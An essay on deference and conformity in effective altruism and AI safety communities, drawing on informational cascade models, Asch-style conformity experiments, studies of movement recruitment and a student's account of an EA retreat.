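All of these people were giving their impressions of EA, and none had measured deference there or among AI safety researchers. Such impressions are hard to check from inside. Shlegeris had written that people's opinions generally improve the longer they have been in EA. Richard Ngo replied that this fails on any question that EA gets systematically wrong, because long-standing members would have worse opinions and nobody would notice, since everyone shared them. Another commenter on Savoie's post suggested that each member might do best by deferring more, while the movement as a whole would be more resilient if its members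 deferred less. Economists have a model that shows how both can be true.

### How a group copies an early mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow those who went before, whatever her own information suggests. Suppose 25 researchers have to say whether a new research agenda is promising, and that it is, though none of them knows it. Each has looked at it privately and formed an impression with a 70% chance of being right. They speak in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons behind them.

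1. The first speaker has only her own impression, so she reports it.
2. The second can tell what the first one thought. If his impression agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and he is undecided. Suppose he then goes with his own.
3. If the first two gave the same answer, the third speaker gives it too. Even if her own impression points the other way, two impressions outweigh one, and there is a 70% chance that the first two are right.
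4. The fourth speaker knows that the third would have agreed in any case, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he agrees as well. So does everyone after him.
5. If the first two gave different answers, those answers cancel out, and the third speaker starts again as if she were the first.

The first two are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and split with probability 0.42. A wrong cascade can begin with the first pair, or with the second pair if the first pair splits, and so on. Its total probability is

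0.09 + (0.42 × 0.09) + (0.42² × 0.09) + … = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%.

If the 25 had voted at the same time without hearing one another, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| 25 people in turn, the undecided toss a coin | 25% |
| 25 people in turn, the undecided follow their own impression | 16% |
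| Majority of 5 independent votes | 16% |
| Majority of 15 independent votes | 5% |
| Majority of 25 independent votes | 2% |

The 25 people who speak in turn do about as well as five people who vote independently. On average, a cascade starts after three or four of them have spoken, and the remaining 21 or so add no information. A group of 1,000 would do no better. In their main example, Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided people toss a coin, which makes the group less accurate because the second speaker sometimes repeats the first one's mistake against his own impression.

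Everyone in this group reasons sensibly. A late speaker who trusted her own impression would be wrong 30% of the time, and joining the cascade almost halves that risk. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) notes that some philosophers defend conformity on these grounds, as a rough way to pool independent data. But once the cascade has begun, each person who joins it improves her own accuracy while withholding an impression that later speakers could have used.

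A respected first speaker can make this worse. If she is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second speaker should follow her even when he disagrees, so the whole group repeats her answer and is wrong 29% of the time. If she were right only 69% of the time, the second speaker would follow his own judgment, and the group's chance of ending in a wrong cascade would fall to about 20%. Everyone after the second speaker is better off with a slightly less accurate first speaker. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a group might do best if its least informed members went first, but doubt this would happen spontaneously. A seminar leader could arrange it by asking the students for their views before giving her own.

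Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on few impressions. In the version with coin tosses, one piece of public evidence slightly weaker than a single private impression is enough to make people consult their own judgement again. When Bikhchandani and colleagues gave everyone an impression that was 75% reliable, the 1,000th person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. That rose to 98% if the public also received about ten pieces of evidence along the way.

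One way to tell a cascade from other kinds of conformity is to see how easily new evidence breaks it. If people agree because they fear losing friends or grants, new evidence won't weaken the agreement much, and it may become harder to break as more people join. Public evidence about what current AI systems can do arrives steadily, so a cascade on that subject shouldn't last long. Evidence on whether a future system would seize power is much scarcer, so a mistaken consensus on that question could last for years.

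The model understates how much people know about one another's reasoning. Its speakers announce only their answers, whereas AI safety researchers publish long arguments that others can check. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 years of this theory and concludes that learning from others can pool information efficiently but can also block it completely. For recruiting, it probably matters most whether newcomers hear reasons or only conclusions. A student at a retreat who learns that ten impressive people have changed careers, but not why, is in much the same position as a speaker in the model who has heard ten answers.

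### Reporting one view and acting on another

The group could avoid most of the loss without anyone ignoring the others. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone can see each person's private impression, even when that person acts against it. In the original model, if the first two speakers are both wrong, everyone after them is wrong too. If impressions are visible, the third speaker may still follow the first two against her own impression, but later speakers can take that impression into account. Once all 25 impressions are known, the majority is right about 95% of the time, even when the first two speakers were wrong.

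This is why it helps to distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered belief. Lewis gives an example of what happens when people confuse the two. Beatrice, who thought the tree was 40% likely to be an oak, hears Adam's 80% and announces 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and gets 60%. The three impressions average only 53%, but Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times. Ines could make the same mistake. If her discussion leader and one of the researchers both got 2029 from the other researcher, she has heard one opinion three times. Counting it once and averaging it with her own 2035 would give 2032.

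A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a milder case, in which people estimate a cow's weight one after another and each combines her own observation with the average of earlier guesses. Individuals were most accurate when everyone based about 78% of their guess on the crowd's average and the rest on their own observation. But under that rule, if the first person has nobody to defer to, her observation still makes up 39% of the average after 100 guesses, and that average is only about as accurate as the average of six independent observers. When everyone relies on the crowd for less than 78%, any one person could be more accurate by copying it completely, so everyone has a reason to let others do the observing.

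Lewis accepts that a community of people who only deferred would stagnate. He proposes that people develop and argue for their own models while admitting that the consensus is more likely to be right. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions about the economy independently of the consensus model but says that a dictator in his position should carry out the consensus policy. *Tools for deferring gracefully* likewise advises anyone who adjusts a probability to account for other people's opinions to share the unadjusted one too, and to say where borrowed opinions came from.

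People may not be able to keep this up. One of Lewis's readers worried that calls for modesty would lead people to state only their adjusted view, which is less useful to others than their own impression. Lewis conceded that few people may be able to spend their working lives on an idea they expect to fail, and that researchers who make discoveries may have to be overconfident. The table is somewhat reassuring, since 15 independent impressions reduce the error to 5%. A field can tolerate many people who defer if its members know who is deferring and don't count those people's views as independent.

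### Spreading researchers across approaches

Researchers with more accurate beliefs still have to decide who should work on what. Suppose ten researchers face a problem that only one of two approaches, A or B, can solve. All ten correctly believe that A has a 60% chance of being the right approach and B has a 40% chance. Each person who works on the right approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose A, the field succeeds 58% of the time. If six choose A and four choose B, it succeeds 83% of the time, because extra people add little to an approach that already has several.

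The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the general point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a field may need some of its members to pursue an idea that everyone, including them, considers less promising. He also argued that ambition could lead researchers to do this. If all ten researchers work on A, each has about a 6% chance of getting the credit, while the first to move to B would have a 12% chance. Researchers who cared only about credit would keep moving until seven were on A and three on B, and the field would then have an 81% chance of success.

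None of them has to think independently. A researcher could take the 60% and 40% entirely on trust and still choose B because too few people were working on it. But she must stand to gain something from that choice. David Moss, replying to Shlegeris, had the impression that people in EA needed to share senior members' views, and be seen deferring to them, to get respect, jobs and grants. If A's supporters hand out the grants, the incentive Kitcher describes disappears, and only someone stubborn or independently funded will try B.

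Kitcher's researchers agree about the odds from the start, but in models the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, people have to learn them. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the set-up with a group of doctors. An old drug works half the time. A new one works slightly more or slightly less often, and the doctors don't know which. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, observes her own patients and those of the colleagues she talks to, and updates her belief correctly. The doctors learn about the new drug only while at least one of them prescribes it.

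Suppose the new drug is better but has a run of bad luck. If every doctor sees every result, all of them may give it up at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that could change their minds. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, some never see the bad results. They go on prescribing the drug, and their successes eventually win back the others. In Zollman's simulations, groups with more connections agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better drug. Disagreement helped because it lasted long enough for more evidence to come in. Starting the doctors with more extreme beliefs, which are harder to shift, had the same benefit.

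This result is a weak reason for AI safety groups to talk to one another less, because it holds only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the better drug worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With drugs that close, a batch of 1,000 patients makes the better one look worse about 46% of the time. If the better drug worked 55% of the time, this would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 batches. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the drugs' success rates, the size of the batches and the number of researchers, with at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. Less contact helped only when there were few researchers, little data at a time and almost no difference between the drugs. Otherwise it just slowed the researchers down. In a preprint, they called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation".

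AI safety has questions of both kinds. A researcher testing whether a monitor catches a model that hides its intentions can run thousands of trials in a week, and has good reason to share the results. But there is very little evidence about which research agenda would best prevent a catastrophe, it is hard to interpret, and only a handful of colleagues work on the question. Choosing an agenda looks more like the narrow case in which Zollman found a benefit, though only loosely. The doctors in his model also share data and never defer to each other's opinions, so the model supports patience with people who disagree more than it supports isolation.

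Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a field diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. That delay will matter more to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years than to those who expect it in 30.

### Which roles need independent judgement

Emrik, another commenter on Savoie's post, proposed that how much people should defer depends on their role as well as their expertise. Someone who allocates money needs accurate beliefs, so she should borrow them from whoever has better information. Someone looking for new ideas should try not to end up with the same beliefs as everyone else, because existing ideas haven't solved the problem. A forecaster whose opinion others will adopt must take care not to pass on the crowd's errors. Emrik added that everyone plays several of these roles, and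 doubted that people could keep their impressions separate from their adjusted beliefs for long.

In AI safety, people who choose research agendas probably need independent judgement most. When a research lead picks an agenda because a more famous researcher favours it, she may commit a team to it for years without adding any information about whether it will work. Other people will then take her choice as evidence, as the third speaker did. People who test threat models also need independence, because their job is to find the step where the model fails. If ten reviewers approve a threat model because its originator is usually right, they haven't tested it.

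Researchers disagree about how far this applies to everyone who does research. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how his project would help to align powerful AI if it went as well as possible, and the researcher said he hadn't really thought about it. Shlegeris believed this made the work less useful, and that the best people in the field could explain how theirs would help. Jeff Kaufman replied that much academic research, especially in mathematics, consists of playing with things nobody understands yet. Max Daniel gave the example of squaring the circle with a ruler and compass. The question stayed open for some 2,000 years, and mathematicians might never have developed the number theory that settled it if they had worked only on things obviously connected to rulers and compasses.

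Shlegeris answered with the example of Andrew Wiles, who noticed that a recent result might lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and then worked on it for seven years. Shlegeris also made clear that a researcher's reasons need to convince only the researcher, which is a much weaker demand. A junior researcher would meet it if she studies how to see inside neural networks because she thinks it would help in many possible futures, but not if she chose the topic because it was on a list of recommended projects.

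A grantmaker is somewhere in between. Emrik's advice to borrow good information makes sense for her, but if every funder borrows it from the same few people, Kitcher's approach B gets no money. She can avoid this by asking applicants and advisers for their independent impressions and averaging them herself.

Engineers, operations staff and people who run experiments within an agreed agenda can take the largest questions on trust. They still need independent judgement about their own work. An engineer who suspects a bug in the code shouldn't defer to a senior colleague who likes the result. People in these roles also have to choose an employer, which is hard to do well on trust alone. One of Savoie's commenters had relied on the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to pick a problem to work on. He thought that after picking a problem, people needed their own view of the field to choose research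 questions, jobs and role models, and said his had taken between a few months and a few years to form.

Some jobs combine both kinds of role. An organiser of an introductory fellowship can book a room without an opinion about AI, but needs one when a participant asks why anyone should believe the first week's reading. Roles also change quickly in a field expected to double in size. Someone hired in 2026 to run other people's experiments may be choosing a research agenda by 2028. Shlegeris warned that people who only defer get no practice at thinking for themselves, and this person may have spent those two years doing what others thought best.

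## Experiments on conformity and studies of other demanding movements

Alice, Bob and the 25 researchers who speak in turn are imaginary, but psychologists and economists have put real people in similar positions since the 1950s. Sociologists have also followed recruits into movements that asked far more of them than an introductory fellowship does. None of these people were joining EA or AI safety. The experiments show how a group changes people's answers, but they can't show whom a group would attract or drive away, because the experimenters put the groups together themselves. The sociologists compare people who joined a movement with people who stayed out, but they rarely measure how much either group defers.

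### Agreeing with a wrong majority

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked male students in the US which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a task that people working alone almost never get wrong. Each student sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. In some rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student answered. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 students gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds.

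When Asch interviewed the students, some said they had decided that the majority must be right. Others had known the majority's answer was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. Only the first group took on a belief because other people held it, but an organiser listening to a discussion group would hear the same thing from both.

Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes a variation in which one other member of the group gave the right answer, and students then went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. So if Alice stops coming to her fellowship, the group loses her objections, and people who half agreed with her may stop saying so.

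Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 students at the University of Bern. Each sat fifth in a row of six with five assistants, who gave wrong answers in six of the ten rounds. Students who received a flat fee followed the wrong majority 33% of the time, though the rate ranged from 10% to 47% across rounds. A meta-analysis of 44 earlier replications, most of them with male American students, found an average of 25%.

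FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Bern experiment and one from Bosnia and Herzegovina as successful replications. The Bosnian students followed the majority in 35.4% of the critical rounds. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of them conformed at least once, and they conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. That is some reason to expect more conformity at a retreat than among strangers. But the Bern students were strangers to the assistants, and Franzen and Mader point out that friends might find it easier to disagree.

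The length of a line is a matter of fact, but much of what a newcomer to AI safety hears is opinion. Franzen and Mader also tested conformity on opinions, by asking their students five political questions. The assistants all said yes in front of some students and no in front of others.

| Question | Students who said yes when the others said yes | Students who said yes when the others said no |
|---|---|---|
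| More power for the Swiss government? | 27% | 3% |
| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% |
| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% |

The average gap between the two groups is 38 percentage points. Nobody answered these questions alone, so the gap combines pressure towards yes in one group with pressure towards no in the other. It therefore doesn't measure how many people gave up their own opinion. In 1955, Richard Crutchfield did include a comparison group of 40 people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of the 50 people who believed that others had agreed.

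One experiment supports the recruiters' view that a conversation achieves more than a reading list. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, gave some people written information against their opinion on a local political issue and had others discuss the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. In the discussion group, 38% changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who only read. The experiment had just 58 participants, and a discussion can contain good arguments as well as pressure.

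The Bern experiment also bears on whether some people are generally deferential. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness, which includes curiosity and imagination, was convincingly linked to conformity, with more open students conforming less. If conformity depends mostly on the situation, there may be few students like Bob for recruiters to select, and changing what happens at a retreat would matter more than changing who attends. But Asch found that about a quarter of his students never gave in and some others nearly always did. People clearly differ in how much they conform, and a personality test with two questions per trait could easily miss the reason.

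### Stakes, fear and deadlines

Some of the Bern students earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer about the lines, and their error rate was 25% instead of 33%. The reward helped them resist the majority a little, but rewards can also increase conformity when a task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) in which 90 people had to identify a man they had just seen in a picture, after two accomplices of the researchers had chosen the wrong man. When participants had got a good look at him, the chance of winning $20 cut conformity by about half, to 15%. When the researchers showed the pictures only briefly, the same prize raised conformity.

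Both results make sense if participants were trying to be right. Someone who can see the answer and has money at stake trusts her own eyes, but if she can't see it, she relies on people who apparently can. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) found a similar effect in an online experiment in which 391 people answered trivia questions and were shown the most popular answer. The more money a correct answer was worth, the more often people chose the popular one.

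A student at her first AI safety retreat resembles the people who saw the pictures only briefly. The organisers tell her that the stakes are enormous, and she can't check the case for short timelines in a weekend. The importance of the subject could make her copy other people's views more, though the organisers may hope it will make her think harder. Copying might be the right choice if the people around her have examined the case more closely.

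Some evidence suggests that people weigh arguments more carefully when the outcome affects them. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played students a recording arguing that they should have to pass an extra exam to graduate. Some were told the exam might start the following year, and others that it was ten years away. Students who might have to take it paid most attention to whether the arguments were good, while the rest paid most attention to whether an expert had made them. But the argument was short, and the students knew the subject well. High stakes probably improve people's judgment when they can evaluate the arguments themselves, but otherwise make them rely more on others.

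Individual rewards can also make a group worse at learning. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi et al., 2019) found that people conformed more when each was paid for their own accuracy than when everyone shared a reward for the group's accuracy. The same conflict between individual rewards and group learning arises in a cascade.

Fear may also increase conformity, and urgent outreach about human extinction is often frightening. John Darley found in 1966 that people conformed more when they expected to receive electric shocks. This is weak evidence about talks on AI risk, because an argument about the next decade is very different from a threat that the experimenter will carry out within the hour.

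In 1991, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster studied how deadlines affect a group's view of dissenters. They asked groups of Israeli scouts to agree on where to hold a camp. In some groups, a scout briefed by the researchers argued for a place the others didn't want. The others thought worse of this scout when the objection came just before the deadline than when it came early in the discussion. In laboratory experiments, the researchers replaced the deadline with unpleasant noise, which also made groups harsher towards a dissenter. They argued that both conditions make people want a definite answer, and a dissenter keeps them from reaching one.

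On this evidence, Alice's question about the foundations of the duty to rescue strangers would get a worse reception on Sunday afternoon than on Friday evening. But the scouts in Kruglanski and Webster's study had to make one decision together and live with it. At a retreat, each student makes her own career decision, so the others have less reason to resent someone who is undecided. An organiser who has to report a number on Monday is in a position more like the scouts'. Kruglanski and Webster measured how people judged a dissenter, not whether dissenters gave in or stayed away the next time.

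A later experiment came closer to testing whether hurry makes people follow leaders. De Grada, Kruglanski and two colleagues (1999) had small groups act as managers dividing a bonus among employees. In groups under time pressure, members pushed each other harder to agree, and a few people did more of the talking, though they were not experts. A direct test would give newcomers the arguments for a view, tell them what experts think, and vary only how long they have to answer. Researchers could easily run it at an AI safety course, since organisers already decide how long participants have.

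### Copying strangers for money

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with people paid for correct guesses. The experimenters chose one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant privately saw one ball from it, and in the basic version the ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Participants then guessed the urn in turn, and everyone learned each guess but not which ball the guesser had seen. In most rounds where the early guesses favoured one urn, a cascade formed, and later participants guessed that urn regardless of their own ball.

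Others doubted that people were reasoning as the model assumes. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the kind of deduction it requires. People may follow a row of guesses just because they match, without noticing when the later ones add no information.

The largest body of evidence suggests that people in these experiments copy too little. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 of them. He found that when participants would have earned more by following the others against their own information, they usually did not. On average, they gave up their own information only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In Anderson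 and Holt's game, suppose a participant has heard two guesses for one urn and holds a ball that points to the other. In theory, the odds that her ball is misleading are exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant would be undecided.

The urn-game results support Gregory Lewis's view that people trust their own conviction too much. They are also hard to reconcile with Asch's experiment, in which students disbelieved their own eyes or pretended to. The experiments differ in at least two ways. Asch's students answered in front of a row of people who all seemed certain. In the urn games, other people were mainly a source of information, and everyone knew that they might have drawn a misleading ball. People may therefore underrate what others know but be sensitive to what others will think of them. If so, being around other people at a retreat would produce more agreement than reading a survey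 of expert opinion, even though the survey would usually be better evidence.

### How a crowd loses its range

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, removed nearly all social pressure. They divided 144 ETH Zurich students into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked them to estimate six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. On two questions they learned nothing about other people's estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. Students earned 1.40 francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other.

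The geometric mean of the students' first estimates was fairly close for the number of murders (174, when the true number was 198) but much too low for the length of the border (338 kilometres, when the true length was 734). When students could see one another's estimates, the estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole didn't become significantly more accurate. The true value moved about one place nearer the edge of the 12 ranked estimates. These students also became more confident than those who hadn't seen anyone else's estimates.

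A theorem that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain this:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity.

All three terms are averages of squared distances. Diversity is how far the estimates are from their own average, and the errors are distances from the truth. Suppose a project will take 10 months, and three researchers estimate 4, 10 and 13, which average 9. After hearing one another, each moves 80% of the way towards 9.

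| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 4, 10 and 13 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| After talking | 8, 9.2 and 9.8 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 1 |

Two of the three are now much closer to the truth, and the one who was exactly right is slightly off. The group's average hasn't changed. If a manager had asked all three beforehand, the range of their answers would have included the right one, and she would have known that the estimate was uncertain. If she asks them afterwards, they nearly agree, and the right answer is outside their range. A funder who consults five AI safety researchers about timelines could likewise read too much into their agreement if the five talk to each other regularly.

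Whether social influence did harm depends on what the estimates are for. Simon Farrell replied to Lorenz and colleagues in the same journal that their individual participants had become more accurate, which is what a newcomer who defers hopes for. Social influence harms those who use the group's estimates, and the group itself if it mistakes agreement for evidence.

Other experiments have found that influence can improve the group's average too. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) attributes part of the conflict among earlier findings to where people's estimates started. For example, if most people begin too low and a few are far too high, moving towards the average can bring the majority closer to the truth. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in 2017 that crowds improved when everyone had about the same influence, but could get worse when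 one person at the centre influenced everyone else. A field in which newcomers mostly listen to a few famous researchers is more like the crowd with one person at the centre.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests, as a remedy, taking account of how strongly each person resists changing their estimate after seeing other people's. Someone who knows the answer has less reason to change, so resistance can be a sign of knowledge. Uninformed people can be stubborn too, however, and the two can't be told apart until someone checks the answers. The method requires recording each person's estimate before and after they see the others. The same record would help to separate quick agreement from deference, and a course could collect it with two short questionnaires.

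### Who joined the Unification Church

None of these experiments followed people who were free to leave for good. The best-known study that did concerns the Unification Church, a religious movement founded by Sun Myung Moon, who presented himself as a new messiah. Full-time members gave up careers to sell flowers and hand out tracts, and agreed to marry people they had never met. The church is a useful comparison because it recruited at residential workshops where newcomers were under strong social pressure, and because a researcher counted how many of them went home. Comparing its recruiting methods with those of student groups does not imply that AI safety is a cult.

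In the 1970s, many people in Britain believed that the Unification Church could brainwash anyone who came to a workshop, and some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979, and she describes the research in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011). In a later article, she explains that she treated the popular belief as a hypothesis: if the workshop alone determined the outcome, everyone who attended should have joined.

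About 90% of those who attended did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that 4% of those who had attended were full-time members after two years. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential recruits at around the same time got very similar results.

Sexton describes workshop recruiters who showered guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and held back important facts about the church. In the US, 18% of members said they hadn't realised until after joining that it was Moon's church. Organisers of AI safety groups say who they are, and anyone can look up their readings. If methods like the church's failed with nine people in ten, a weekend with an AI safety group is unlikely to overpower many students.

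Critics of the church thought 4% was high. At a rally by the evangelist Billy Graham, perhaps 1% of the audience came forward, and those people then went back to their families and jobs. The church's camp at Boonville, California, also had a reputation for recruiting more systematically and effectively than the church did in London, so Barker's count may not reflect the church's most effective recruiting.

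A low joining rate does not rule out a strong filter. Suppose a workshop has the same mix as the invented campus, with 300 checkers and 700 adopters. If 10% of each kind join, 30 of the 100 recruits are checkers. If 3% of the checkers and 13% of the adopters join, there are still 100 recruits, but only 9 are checkers. Barker needed to know how joiners differed from everyone else to tell these cases apart.

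To find out, she collected questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend, according to British Religion in Numbers (BRIN), a catalogue of surveys. She also gave questionnaires to comparison groups, interviewed randomly chosen members (usually for eight hours or more), and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

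According to Sexton's review, members were mostly middle-class people in their twenties, and two-thirds were men. They were no less educated and no more disturbed than non-members. Many came from happy families but had gone through an unhappy or unconfident period later than most people do. In some ways, British members had more in common with the British comparison group than with members from other countries. There was no strong evidence that members were unusually suggestible.

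Members differed most from other people in how they answered a question about their ideals at the time they met the church. Other people tended to name an ideal such as career success or spiritual fulfilment, while members often chose "something" and said that they hadn't known what. That sounds a lot like Bob. So Barker's work supports part of Hawking's picture, in which immersive recruiting attracts people who are looking for a purpose. It doesn't support the further claim that such people are deferential, since someone could easily lack a purpose and still exercise independent judgment. Her methods weren't designed to show how readily someone gives way to a group, and a member who looks back at his ideals after converting may remember more emptiness than there was.

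Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time, and that those who have been through deprogramming condemn their old movement much more than those who left on their own. She also criticises her colleagues for rarely using comparison groups. One study explained why young people join cults by listing a search for family, security, adventure, attention and several other things that nearly all young people want. She observes that someone who read enough of this work might wonder why every young adult hadn't joined. The same caution applies to describing the typical EA or AI safety recruit without describing the students who came to the first session and didn't return.

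Barker's account of life after joining the Unification Church suggests that recruits don't always stay deferential. Members found it hard to voice doubts, because outsiders seemed satanic and fellow members might feel obliged to report the doubts to the leaders. Some found that they could discuss with Barker, who was neither an outsider nor a believer, what they couldn't discuss with anyone else. But by the mid-1980s, recruits from the early 1970s were in their late thirties and had children, and many resisted orders they would once have followed. Some members openly passed around newsletters attacking the leadership. If people could become more independent within the Church, some probably do within AI safety, where researchers publish their disagreements under their own names. However, this change would be hard to see in a fast-growing field.

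### Who went to Mississippi

In 1964, civil rights organisations invited students, most of them white and from the northern US, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching. Volunteers for the project, known as Freedom Summer, had to pay their own way and risked arrest, beatings and death. In June, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three civil rights workers, including a volunteer who had just arrived.

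The sociologist Doug McAdam found the students' application forms some 20 years later. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew after the organisers had accepted them. This comparison is better than those in most studies of movements, because everyone in it had agreed to the same demanding request and had filled in the form before anyone knew who would go.

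The students who went believed in the cause about as strongly as those who withdrew, but they belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. In a later analysis with Ronnelle Paulsen, McAdam found that personal ties had the most influence when they reinforced an identity that mattered to the applicant. For example, a Christian whose friends at church supported the project could come to feel that going was part of being a Christian.

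If AI safety works the same way, agreement and commitment have different causes, and a group that counts career changes is measuring commitment. A student may accept the case for working on AI risk after reading alone for a year, then leave her degree within a month of meeting five people who are doing the same. To an outsider, this looks like a hasty conversion. In Kairos's experience, short workshops work best with people who already know the ideas, which would fit this pattern.

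Someone who has checked the reasons for acting, and whose friends only give her the courage to act on them, isn't deferring by the definition used here. Many of the Freedom Summer volunteers were defying their parents and most of white America, which takes a kind of independence. But a person can be independent of the wider society and still depend heavily on a small circle, and the application forms couldn't show how many volunteers would have contradicted the project's leaders. The forms also don't cover students who never applied, so they can't show whether the first invitation put off people who wanted to think for longer.

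McAdam's findings suggest a different filter from Hawking's, because recruiting through friends favours people who already have friends inside. A physicist who independently concludes that AI is dangerous but knows nobody in the field would resemble the applicants who withdrew. Selecting for connections could make a field narrow even if everyone in it had checked the arguments.

### How an organisation fills up with similar people

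In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how an organisation can become more uniform over the years without anybody intending it. People apply to organisations where they expect to find others like themselves. The organisation hires applicants who seem to share the qualities of its existing members. Some of the new employees find that they don't fit, and they leave. Each step reduces variety, and the founders' character has a lasting influence because it affects who joins first.

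This is close to what Carla Zoe Cremer feared from hiring for value-alignment, though Schneider was writing about organisations in general. He thought similarity helped people cooperate, but warned that it could leave an organisation unable to recognise or respond to changes around it. In his account, an organisation would drift towards uniformity even if its recruiters had no targets, deadlines or retreats, so slower outreach alone wouldn't solve the problem.

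Schneider and three colleagues tested the prediction in 1998 with personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation were more alike than would be expected by chance. Because the study measured them only once, it can't show which of the three steps made them alike. Adults' personalities change slowly, so selection is a more likely explanation than the influence of colleagues. Opinions can change faster. Someone can pick up her new colleagues' view of AI timelines within weeks, so evidence about personality is of little use in explaining how a research team came to agree.

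The evidence that people leave when they don't fit is also weaker than the theory suggests. A review by Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) found that people who felt they didn't fit their organisation were more likely to think about quitting, but the link with actually quitting was considerably weaker. People need the income, and perhaps also stay because they like the work. In AI safety, a few donors fund many of the jobs, so someone who no longer fits at one organisation may have few others to go to and might keep quiet instead of leaving.

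Schneider and colleagues used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by traits such as whether they prefer company or solitude. It doesn't measure deference, and a firm staffed entirely by contrarians would look just as uniform.

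## First-hand accounts from student groups, retreats and workshops

Much of the evidence on EA and AI safety comes from participants and organisers who chose to write about their own experience, whereas Eileen Barker could count how many of the Unification Church's guests went home. Most of these accounts describe EA groups, although the belief they discuss is usually that AI safety matters more than anything else.

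### Three months at Columbia

Dave Banerjee first heard of Columbia University's EA group as a first-year student, when it was rumoured to be a cult. He was intrigued, and a friend taking its introductory fellowship told him something interesting every week. Banerjee recounts in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) that he signed up that spring and felt he had found people who actually cared about improving the world. When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they told him about the EA Global conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people building groups focused on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. He went to both within three months of joining.

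He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference and enjoyed it. At the retreat he felt lost because people were discussing ideas he knew nothing about. He mostly nodded and told them it made sense. After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone he met said AI safety was the most important problem, and by the time he went home he thought so too.

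Several months later, he reread some well-known criticisms of EA and felt duped. In the meantime, people at the retreat and at later events had responded warmly when he said he was now a longtermist who cared about AI safety. He didn't need to give reasons for that view, but people expected him to explain himself once he began saying that he might not be a longtermist.

This was deference, and Banerjee also seems to have treated each conversation as a little more evidence. But most people who go to a retreat for longtermist organisers are already longtermists, so their agreement was predictable and gave him little new evidence.

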